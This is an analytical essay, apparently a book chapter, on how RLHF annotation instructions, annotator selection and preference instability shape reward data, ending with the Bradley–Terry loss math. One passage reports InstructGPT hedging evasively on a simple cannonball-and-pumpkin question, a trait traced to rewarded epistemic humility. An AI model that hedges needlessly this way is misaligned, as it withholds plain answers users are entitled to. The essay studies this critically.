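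The annotators don't seem to have found the mixture confusing. All nineteen who answered an anonymous survey agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. This is some evidence that the instructions were well written, but it is also what one would expect if people switch from "what would I want?" to "what did this person want?" without noticing.

### What the annotators could not see

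An annotator trying to guess what a customer wanted could not see where the customer would use the output. A paragraph of insults would be harmful in a public chatbot but useful to someone building an insult filter.

Earlier in the project, the researchers asked annotators whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions that annotators could answer from the text alone, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class or contained violent content. The change was sensible, but if a customer wanted insults for a filter, annotators would still mark down a useful output.

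### When the instructions change

Ouyang and colleagues moved truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness in the instructions for the final evaluations because they expected annotators' marks to follow them. The change would have had little point if the marks simply reported what annotators liked, since revising a document doesn't change people's tastes. It is harder to say how closely the marks followed the instructions, and the researchers write that the exact effect of different instructions and interface designs on the data, and on the final model, needs more study.

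The researchers do suspect one effect, which is excessive hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately because it would depend on factors such as the distance and the cannonball's size, weight and density. It then listed possible outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The researchers note that the pumpkin would probably explode.

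Ouyang et al. (2022) instructed annotators to reward epistemic humility, or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. They suspect that annotators therefore tended to reward outputs that hedged, and that the reward model learned this preference. Optimisation would then make hedging more common, even in answers to simple questions such as what happens when a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin.

The researchers suspect this but did not measure it, and they chose the prompt to illustrate the fault. Their suspicion is plausible, because hardly anyone who wonders about a cannonball and a pumpkin would prefer the evasive answer. If they are right, the hedging came from a rule that annotators applied more broadly than anyone intended. Someone who treated the training data as people's preferences might conclude that people like evasive answers, and would look for the fix in the wrong place.

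### Choosing annotators who agree

The researchers also had some control over whose judgements they collected, because they chose their team of about 40 contractors through a four-part screening test. In the first two parts, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers measured how closely the answers matched their own. In the third, candidates wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers graded out of 7. In the fourth, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers asked this because the law did not allow them to hire on demographic criteria.

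The researchers applied soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the flags and on the rankings, and a grade of 6 out of 7 for the replies, then made the final choice subjectively. They reasonably wanted people who were alert to harm and sensitive to the preferences of different groups. But a candidate who ranked outputs sincerely and carefully, but differently from the researchers, was less likely to join the team. Selection therefore made the team's stated preferences partly the researchers' own, even before anyone had read the instructions.

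The training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the held-out annotators 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high for such a complex task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, however, that the 72.6% came after a screening procedure that favoured people who agreed with the researchers.

The held-out annotators had not taken the screening test, yet they agreed with one another more than the screened annotators did. People from the same suppliers could therefore reach this level of agreement without screening. The gap doesn't show that screening made agreement worse, because the two groups may have ranked different outputs. Agreement alone also doesn't show which task the annotators were doing. Two annotators may agree because they share a taste, because the request makes clear what the user wanted, or because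 they have read the same rule.

### The researchers' standard and the worker's own

Stiennon and colleagues tried to reduce the annotators' task to applying a standard. Their instructions for judging summaries list six qualities, roughly in order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The instructions give no firm rules for trading one quality against another. New annotators were expected to learn the balance through practice and feedback, which left much of the standard unwritten.

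The standard also varied with the material. For news articles, the researchers told annotators to care less about fluent sentences, because the reference summaries were originally bullet points. An annotator who liked flowing prose would have had to set aside some of that preference when the work switched from Reddit posts to news.

The researchers also had to build the standard among themselves. They agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed together. If each of them had been reporting what they liked, discussion might have changed a few minds, but it probably wouldn't have removed nearly all the disagreement. They were working out what should count as a good summary. Ziegler and colleagues, who had a looser arrangement with their annotators, agreed with them on only 44% of choices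 in the happy-fiction task and 38% in the Reddit task, against 25% by chance.

Bai and colleagues came closest to asking annotators what they themselves liked, because their crowdworkers wrote their own requests and so did not have to guess what another user wanted. The detailed instructions are in the first person, and workers were to ask whether a response was a thoughtful and honest attempt to "directly help me". The main weakness is that workers may not have needed the help they requested. For instance, someone who asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat, which is the example in the instructions, may not own either animal.

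Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, but they gave some rules. They told workers never to reward a made-up website or statistic. If someone asked what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta cost, a response with an exact price counted as terrible, because the model could not have known it, and a response that mentioned the assistant's son and his expertise with farm animals counted as dishonest. The researchers also asked workers to check specific factual claims, and they discussed difficult cases with their regular workers in a chat channel.

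Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, criticise this approach as hands-off. They argue that it shows a lack of commitment to clear guidelines on acceptable behaviour, and that relying on crowdworkers' interpretations may produce inconsistency and dilute ethical standards. They are probably right about inconsistency, since the workers often disagreed with the researchers. Their criticism about guidelines is less fair, at least on honesty. More importantly, their objection assumes that the data is meant to set a standard. If a developer wanted to know what people find helpful, giving annotators a definition of helpfulness would spoil the data.

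Bai and colleagues had workers review each other's conversations to see whether agreement could serve as a quality check. They found that agreement between the writer and the reviewer was a poor guide to a conversation's quality. Workers who often discussed difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because the choice between two responses was harder, so dismissing workers for disagreeing would have lost some of the most interesting conversations.

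### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

Researchers had already named this choice in other kinds of text labeling. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, the dataset's creators encourage annotators to give their own views, so the labels work like a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, the creators write down one view and ask every annotator to apply it. A sociologist studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

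They tested the difference by having three groups of 20 annotators label 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, and received detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question as the second, but received only a short definition.

| Group | What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
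|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | A question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance, so 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Annotators who assigned the two labels at random, in the same proportions as the descriptive group, would still have agreed about two thirds of the time, so 73.9% agreement is low.

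The control group's results are the most useful for RLHF. Its members were asked about criteria, but they agreed with each other no more than people describing their feelings did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with little instruction tend to apply their own views. The same probably holds for words like "helpful" and "harmless". If a developer asks which response is more helpful and adds a one-sentence definition, annotators will mostly use their own idea of helpfulness. The experiment covered only one subject and a yes-or-no label, though, so it doesn't show how long the guidelines for ranking chatbot answers would need to be.

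Stiennon and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time in two-way comparisons, where chance agreement is 50%. The same correction for chance gives a kappa of about 0.44, between those of Röttger's descriptive and prescriptive groups. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but annotators who had learned a standard and still used their own judgement for much of the work might be expected to agree about this much.

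Röttger and colleagues think datasets in the middle are the least useful, because they neither capture a range of views nor apply one view consistently. RLHF data is hard to use descriptively. Representing a population's views on each item would take dozens or even hundreds of annotators from it, but both OpenAI teams usually collected one judgement per comparison to save money and time. The usual reward model then gives each answer a single score, so any differences of opinion in the data would mostly disappear.

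Prescriptive annotation suits the method better. It also makes disagreement between annotators easier to interpret, because either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need revising. Outsiders can read the guidelines and object to them. But no guidelines cover every case, and Röttger and colleagues accept that annotators will fill the gaps with personal judgement.

Guessing what a user wanted does not fit either category very well. Unlike a descriptive label, the guess can be wrong, but no guidelines contain the right answer. If two annotators disagree about whether a story's writer wanted encouragement, at least one is wrong, and rewriting the guidelines will not show which.

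### Principles, specifications and AI raters

In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic researchers went further towards the prescriptive approach. They used human comparisons to train the model to be helpful, but for harmlessness they had a language model compare the responses using principles they had written. One principle, which Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues quote, is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say".

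No person compared the two responses, and the rating model was predicting what an imaginary good person would do, so the resulting comparisons are not anyone's stated preferences. The people whose views matter most are those who chose the adjectives in the principle.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues make two objections. The first is that asking for the "less harmful" response tolerates harm, because both responses may be harmful. This is true of every comparison between two options, including those that people make. The second, more serious objection is that people understand wisdom and politeness differently, and that the virtues may conflict. A one-line principle resembles the short definition that Röttger's control group received. A model may apply such a principle more consistently than twenty people would, but consistency does not show which meaning of "wise" the model is applying.

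Developers can give AI raters any task they give human raters, except reporting what they like in the ordinary sense. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes the prompts for two tasks given to the same AI judge. For harmlessness, the judge applies criteria, such as whether a response is discriminatory or gives consequential advice without care. For a dataset of Reddit answers, the judge predicts which of two answers readers would be more likely to upvote. The Reddit prompt includes a reminder that people often upvote what they find entertaining, and it ends with the words "Preferred Answer".

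Developers have since written longer statements of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) covers such specifications as well as rubrics, which are scoring criteria that a developer writes for a particular prompt so that an AI can grade the answers. When a rater, human or AI, works from such a document, the rating shows how well an answer conforms to it. This makes the standard easier to criticise. If a published rule told raters to penalise unrequested criticism of creative work, a novelist could quote the rule and argue against it, which nobody could do with the private intuitions of forty contractors. But "human preferences" would then be a poor name for the ratings, unless it meant the preferences of the people who wrote the rule.

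### The short story under three questions

Suppose one annotator sees the short-story request with Response A, which praises the story, and Response B, which criticizes it. The user's message mentions sending the story to a magazine.

The developer could ask, "Which response would you rather receive about a story of your own?" This annotator writes poems, shows them to nobody and hates criticism from strangers, so she marks A. The developer could instead ask, "Which response is closer to what this writer wanted?" People who mention a magazine usually want to know whether their work is ready, so she marks B, though she isn't sure. The developer could also ask, "Which response better follows our rules to be accurate about the quality of the work, mention the most important fault, and stay polite?" She marks B again, this time without hesitation.

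Small changes to the situation show what each answer depends on. If the message had said only "I finished my first story and I'm so happy!", her guess would probably change to A, but the response she likes better and her reading of the rules would stay the same. A retired editor in her place might like B better. If the developer rewrote the rules to put encouragement first for beginners, only the answer to the question about rules would change.

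| Question to the annotator | Her mark | The answer changes with | Suitable alignment target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you rather receive? | A | the annotator | Preferences, if the annotators are users or resemble them |
| Which is closer to what this writer wanted? | B, unsure | the user's message | Expressed intentions |
| Which better follows our rules? | B | the developer's rules | Values, if the rules set out how an assistant ought to behave |

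Ouyang and colleagues say they aim at user intent, so the question about the writer suits their purpose best, and most of their lines on helpfulness are versions of it. Their guiding principle for borderline cases is closer to "which would you rather receive?", which would better suit a developer who wanted to know what people like. Replacing it with "which output would this user rather receive?" would give annotators a tie-breaker that is still about user intent.

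Asking annotators about rules suits a developer who wants the assistant to follow principles, as Gabriel recommends. It can also serve the user's interests if the rules describe what is good for people who show their writing to a chatbot. Either way, someone has to justify the rules, because agreement among annotators shows only that they understood them.

A developer who wanted informed preferences could extend the question about the writer to "Which response would this writer want if they knew what the magazine's editor knows?" Annotators would need to know what the editor knows to answer this, and most have never edited a magazine.

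## Whether an annotator's answer reports a stable preference

The developer asked the poet only once which response she would rather receive. She marked A, but she might mark B if she saw the same two responses again later. RLHF datasets seldom show whether annotators change their answers like this, because developers rarely give the same person the same item twice. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) notes that earlier work on the reliability of preference data has mostly reported how often two annotators agree. Agreement doesn't measure whether each annotator's answer is stable, since two annotators may agree today although either would answer differently next week, or disagree for years without either changing their answer.

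The missing measure is test–retest reliability, or how consistently a person answers the same question at different times. Survey researchers have used it for decades, and their results give some reason to doubt that annotators' answers are stable.

### Non-attitudes

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers correlated only weakly, which suggested that many respondents had no stable opinion and had answered anyway. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

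Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this research to annotation. They cite Jon Krosnick, who explains that people answer questions they have no opinion on to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and who found that the pattern of answers shifts dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know". They also cite John Zaller's finding that these answers, called non-attitudes, neither predict what people do nor fit their views on related subjects. Well-informed people also give them to questions they have never considered.

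Annotators are paid to answer, and the form may not let them decline. If they have to choose between "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and "Hello! What can I do for you?", they will pick one, and the dataset will record a preference even if they have none.

### Constructed preferences

A person can also care about the matter and still have no ready answer. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people may choose one gamble over another and yet put a higher price on the one they turned down. If people looked up a fixed ranking, choosing and pricing would give the same order. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking and build a preference while answering, from whichever considerations seem relevant. Wording can change which ones seem relevant. People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a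 10% mortality rate.

InstructGPT's annotators both scored and ranked outputs, so a similar reversal could occur there. The poet could waver for the same reason. She values both kindness and honesty, and may think first of kindness if she has just opened a rejection letter, or of honesty if she has just sat through a friend's dull reading that nobody dared criticise.

A constructed preference still carries some information, since both of the poet's answers come from things she cares about. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if an annotator picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A and train on it. But they worry that the same percentage could come from someone who has no preference, or who is responding to the wording or order of the options.

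### Different readings of "helpful"

Annotators may also hold steady preferences about different things. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. For the short story, the first would probably mark B and the second A, and each would give the same answer again a month later. They might even want the same things from a chatbot and disagree only about which of those things count as "helpful".

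Asking annotators the same question again can't detect whether they read it differently from one another, because a repeat compares each annotator's answer only with their own earlier one. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understood the criteria, or testing statistically whether an item works differently for different groups. If people want different things, the developer might personalise the model, but if they have read the question differently, the developer should rewrite it.

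*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how alike language models' answers are, found that annotators were consistent with themselves but did not agree much with each other. They rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. No repeated rating moved by more than one point. Yet agreement between annotators on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The annotators may have understood "meaning" differently, or understood it the same way but applied it more or less strictly. They rated similarity rather than preference, so the study shows only that people can be consistent when they compare texts.

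### Four categories and their tests

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether annotations are preferences before asking how to combine them. They sort answers into four categories.

| Category | What produces the answer | Signs | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers to complete the task | Very different scores for the same item at different times, with no plausible basis for a preference | Exclude or give less weight |
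| Constructed preference | The annotator assembles a judgement from whatever stands out | Different scores for equivalent content in different words | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The annotator is confused, careless or misusing the scale | Illogical scores, such as a high one for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | Stability over time and across wordings; a fit with behaviour and related views | Train on it, and represent differences between people |

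They propose four checks. A developer can repeat an item at a later time, change its wording, reverse the order of the options, or compare answers to different items that concern the same value. For repeated items, an annotator's consistency is

(repeats on which the annotator gives the same answer) ÷ (all repeats the annotator answers).

For a choice between two responses, tossing a coin would produce a value near 0.5. Ghafouri and colleagues treat scores on a 100-point scale as the same if they are within 15 points of each other.

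### The greeting with three scores

They tried the first check on PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers. In 136 of 683 candidate pairs of similar items (20%), the same annotator had scored the two items at least 15 points apart. All but one of these 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. More than half therefore involved two different answers, which a developer wants annotators to score differently. In a robustness check on a much wider pool, the inconsistent share was 55% instead of 20%, so the figure depends heavily on which pairs are included.

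The cleaner evidence comes from the 44 pairs in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 pairs (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 (9%) as measurement artefacts and 1 (2%) as a genuine but unsettled preference. These are shares of the inconsistent pairs only. The researchers do not say how many identical repeats received steady scores, so the 57% does not show how common non-attitudes are among annotations in PRISM or elsewhere.

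Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking example is an annotator who saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored the answer 10, 50 and 100. The three scores form three pairs, 40, 50 and 90 points apart, so one annotator's scores for one greeting probably account for three of the 44 cases. Ghafouri and colleagues class this as a non-attitude because they can think of no preference that would explain scores across the whole scale for such a greeting.

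They may be right, but the annotator could also have held the same mild opinion each time and expressed it with different scores. A score of 100 could mean that nothing was wrong with the reply, 50 that it was nothing special, and 10 that it hardly counted as an answer. By their own definitions, the variation would then be a measurement artefact. Scores of exactly 50 appear in several of their other examples, including a reply to a thank-you message that received 100 and 50. Annotators may choose the midpoint to show they have no view, or leave the control where it started.

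A comparison would avoid some of this trouble. If the annotator had seen the greeting beside a rude reply, he or she would very likely have picked the greeting all three times, regardless of what 50 meant on the scale. If the other reply had been an equally polite greeting, though, the pick would probably have been arbitrary. The five RLHF papers relied mainly on comparisons or rankings, so the inconsistency in PRISM's scores doesn't directly carry over to them.

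Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by their own judgement, as they acknowledge. Every case had already failed the check over time, so that check couldn't separate the categories. Instead, they looked at the content and asked, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, along with 7 of the 8 factual ones. Much of this pattern follows from how they sorted the cases, though they treat it as evidence that the categories are meaningful.

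The pattern also fits poorly with their claim that these failures are common for the value judgements that matter most to alignment. Only 4 of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of the 4 was a non-attitude. One annotator scored a model's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Someone could see that reply as balanced or as evasive, which is why they class the case as a constructed preference. The cases without any apparent preference came from greetings, thanks and simple facts, and a developer could leave most of them out of the training data without losing much.

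### Two wordings of one request

For value judgements, Ghafouri and colleagues used the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). One hundred people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100, guided by their own values and without seeing any model answers. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, so we should expect more wavering than in ordinary annotation.

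Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests and judged three of the pairs equivalent in meaning. In 281 cases, one person had rated both wordings of an equivalent pair. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7% (47 cases).

Only 5% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart to two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, which nearly everyone considered harmless. The figure was 22% for two questions about finding flaws in software and 24% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person scored the first reactor request 100 and the second 0.

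It's debatable whether the reactor requests are equivalent. One asks how to raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms. The other asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, which sounds a little more like the goal of a reckless engineer. The average scores were 80 and 65, so the annotators as a group saw a difference. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the paper says independent validation would help.

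For the software questions the averages were almost identical, 48 and 49, so individual ratings must have moved in both directions. This looks more like ordinary inconsistency than a response to particular words. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so we can't tell how many of the 47 large gaps would have appeared without a change of wording. Ghafouri and colleagues nonetheless hold that any difference within an equivalent pair must come from the wording. A follow-up survey doesn't settle the matter, because it had 15 participants and the 13% who showed a large shift were two people.

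The four remaining pairs differed in a way that should have made one request more harmful. In 31 of 392 cases, annotators scored the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. It's hard to explain those two scores by the annotator's values, but the annotator could have misread the scale for one request.

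### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority judgement, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. They measure inconsistency here without repeated or reworded items. They group the requests by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculate for each annotator and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the scores within the theme ÷ variance expected in random sets of that annotator's scores.

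A ratio near 1 means the annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across themes. Most annotators had ratios below 1. Annotators below the median ratio rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more permissive.

However, the ratio may not measure instability. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests at many levels of harm, so a careful annotator should give very different scores within a theme. Someone who scores every request involving children at 95 will have a low ratio, while someone who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a predator's will have a higher one. The first person counts as more consistent and is also harsher. The 13-point gap could therefore reflect two stable ways of judging harm.

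The 18.6% also seems to overstate the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. In the simulation behind it, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority view. Compared with draws from everyone, the label flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure seems to be the sum of the two, 28 of 150, but a developer who removed inconsistent annotators would see only the 17 flips, or 11.3%. The paper gives no comparison with a random half of the annotators, which would also change some labels in a dataset full of borderline requests.

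### Inattention and practical success

These annotators may have been bored or hurried. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items, but they give no figures for this. They also note that inconsistency varies with content and wording. That is weak evidence against inattention, because people probably pay least attention to content such as greetings. In describing the four measurement artefacts, they themselves say that the annotator may not have read the response. One of these annotators gave a score of 91 to a reply that merely repeated the user's message.

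The analysis of annotators' backgrounds is more useful. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio, so a developer couldn't fix the problem by hiring annotators with different traits. Inattention and non-attitudes both produce uninformative answers, but the remedies differ. Better pay or a slower pace might help a hurried annotator, while an annotator with no opinion needs to be allowed to say so.

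Another objection is that RLHF works. If annotators' answers were mostly noise, a second group of annotators would be unlikely to have preferred InstructGPT's outputs about as often as the first group did. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that stable preferences probably lie behind many judgements in which one response is clearly better. They reply that averaging removes errors only when the errors don't lean in one direction, and that some of the errors they found are systematic. They are right about averaging, but their main evidence that the errors are systematic is the inconsistency ratio.

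They did not train a reward model on filtered data, and they say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting would improve one. Their argument gives developers a good reason to test stability, but no evidence yet that acting on the results produces a better model.

Testing whether annotators repeat their answers can be inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. On a job of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. They also recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, so someone who did only 100 comparisons would need to repeat 15–20% of them.

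### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a small study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, tested whether participants would make the same choices twice, a check that most RLHF datasets lack. Participants saw two responses and picked the one they would prefer to receive, so their answers were stated preferences in the ordinary sense. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons and chose the same response 68.0% of the time.

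Annotators agreed with their first answer 73.9% of the time when they had called one response "much better", and 58.6% of the time, not far above chance, when they had called it "slightly better". The sample was only ten people, and the "slightly better" group had only about 29 comparisons, so a few changed answers would move that figure noticeably. Still, the researchers relied only on the "much better" answers when they tested their models.

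Some of the changes may come from indifference, which Ghafouri and colleagues' categories leave out. A person who is sure that two responses are equally good has a settled view, but will pick at random if forced to choose. The participants could answer "about the same", but a slight leaning can easily disappear in three days.

How annotators read can also indicate a close call. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two responses before choosing. Annotators who went back and forth at least twice disagreed with others more often, which the paper interprets as indecision. Annotators who re-read were more likely to agree. The study found no bias towards the first or second response, which is reassuring about order effects, at least in that dataset.

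Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when someone replaces their answer. Fifty participants chose the better of two chatbot responses and then explained their choice on a separate page. Four times per participant, that page showed the response they had rejected and labeled it as their choice. Participants did not object in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant had chosen a response that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

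Wu's experiment gives reason to doubt written justifications, which some developers might use to check whether an answer was sincere. It is weaker evidence about the choices themselves. The explanation page didn't show the responses side by side, so participants had to remember a text they had read once and had no personal stake in. The swap also came after the choice, and an ordinary RLHF dataset would record the original choice. The experiment shows that people can forget what they chose or fail to object, but it didn't test whether they would choose the same response again.

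### What an unstable answer is evidence of

Suppose the poet marks A on Monday and B on Thursday, though the story, the question and her circumstances have not changed. Her Monday answer accurately records the preference she stated that day. It is a poor guide to what she would say next time, and a developer who collected only one answer would not know that.

Her marks are not good evidence of revealed preferences either. If we treat them as choices, they violate the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, since she picked A when B was available and then B when A was available. At most they suggest that she is nearly indifferent. If she had no opinion, her mark gives little reason to expect that she would return to a chatbot that praised her poems or leave one that criticised them.

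The link to ideal preferences is looser. She might waver only because she doesn't know how editors read submissions, and would settle firmly on B if someone told her. Her changing answers don't show that she lacks an ideal preference, but neither answer is good evidence of what it is.

A stable answer isn't enough either. The crowdworkers who preferred replies with broken links might have picked the same replies every time they were asked.

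## What a reward model learns from comparisons

Annotators supply choices, but a reward model has to produce scores, so developers need a formula that connects the two. The usual formula comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The formula treats each choice as partly random, so annotators usually choose the answer with the higher score, but not always.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

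Write r(A) for the score of Response A and r(B) for the score of Response B. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that an annotator chooses A as

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves an expression that contains only the difference between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

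The formula also runs backwards. If a share p of annotators choose A, the difference in scores is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)),

which statisticians call the log odds. If 73% choose A, the difference is ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27), or about 0.99.

### The loss function in InstructGPT

A developer finds the scores by training the reward model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. In slightly simplified notation, the loss that Ouyang and colleagues used is

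loss(θ) = −E[ log σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) ) ] ÷ [K(K − 1) ÷ 2].

In this formula, x is the user's request, w is the response the annotator preferred, and l is the other response in the pair. A language model with adjustable parameters θ produces the score r. E is an average over the dataset. K, the number of responses the annotator ranked, is between 4 and 9, so each ranking gives 6 to 36 pairs.

Suppose the model scores A above B by 0.99, which gives a predicted probability of 0.73 that an annotator chooses A. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Now suppose 73 of 100 annotators chose A. The average loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.58 if A leads by 0.99, and 0.67 if A leads by 2. It is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of annotators who chose A.

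A developer rarely has a hundred judgements of one pair of responses. The reward model has to estimate the share of annotators who would prefer each response from judgements of similar requests and responses, so its score for the short story depends partly on annotators' choices on other people's requests about poems and cover letters.

An annotator who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C, even if they never compared those two directly. In separate comparisons, the same annotator could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Bradley–Terry model allows such a cycle, but a ranking can't record it, so comparisons taken from rankings may look more consistent than comparisons made separately.

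### Where the randomness comes from

Economists reach the same formula from a theory of choice. In a random utility model, a person's utility for an option is a fixed part plus a random part, and the person picks the option with the highest total:

U(A) = v(A) + ε(A).

If the random parts are independent and follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the probability of picking A is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, with v as the score. Daniel McFadden set out this approach to analysing choices in 1974, and economists have since fitted models of this family to both purchases and surveys.

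The random part stands for whatever the analyst can't see, such as a person's changing mood, a misreading, or a lasting difference between people. If annotators split evenly between A, which offers praise, and B, which offers criticism, each of them may be undecided, or half may firmly want praise and the other half firmly want criticism. A and B would get the same scores in both cases, although a chatbot developer should probably treat the two cases very differently.

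### Only differences count

The loss depends only on the difference between r(A) and r(B), so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, so they shifted the scores to make the annotators' demonstrations average 0. A positive score therefore doesn't mean a response is good.

Annotators also compare only responses to the same request. A developer could add 10 to every score for short-story requests and leave the scores for recipes alone, and the reward model's loss would stay the same. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that developers nevertheless want a function that can score any request paired with any response. If a recipe scores 3 and a short story scores 1, no annotator has judged the recipe to be better. This has little effect on the assistant's training, because the assistant can't choose which request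 it gets.

The size of a reward difference measures how reliably annotators choose A over B, which is only weak evidence of how much they care. If every annotator very slightly preferred A, they would all choose it, and the fitted difference would grow without limit. The difference would be only 0.41 if 60% strongly preferred A and 40% mildly preferred B.

### The same equation for different kinds of choice

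The formula doesn't take into account where the choices came from. It gives a score difference of 0.99 whether 73 of 100 annotators tick Response A, 73 of 100 shoppers buy one brand of coffee over another, or 73 of 100 trainees applying a company rulebook pick the same expense claim as the more suspicious. The shoppers' choices are evidence of revealed preferences. The annotators' ticks may record stated preferences, depending on the question. The trainees applied a rule, so their choices don't depend on how they feel about the expense claims.

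The formula fits all of these datasets perfectly, as it must when there are only two options. With three options it can fail. If 73% choose A over B and 73% choose B over C, the formula predicts that 88% will choose A over C, and a developer can check this against the annotators' choices. But passing the check shows only that the pattern of choices matches the formula. People who carefully apply one rule may well pass more easily than people who report their own tastes, so a good fit could come from data that contain hardly any of the annotators' own preferences.

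In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) prefer the name "reward model" because it describes a target for optimisation rather than an accurate representation of human values. They also ask whether professional crowdworkers follow their instructions or their "innate values". The fitted scores would look the same either way, so answering that question would require studying the workers.

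### Pooling two questions about the short story

The problem gets worse when one dataset contains answers to different questions. Suppose 100 annotators compare A, which praises the story, with B, which points out its faults. When asked "Which would you rather receive?", 90 choose A. Another 100 annotators make the same comparison but are asked "Which would help the user more?", and 30 choose A.

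| Comparisons used | Share choosing A | r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|
| "Which would you rather receive?" | 90% | 2.20 |
| "Which would help the user more?" | 30% | −0.85 |
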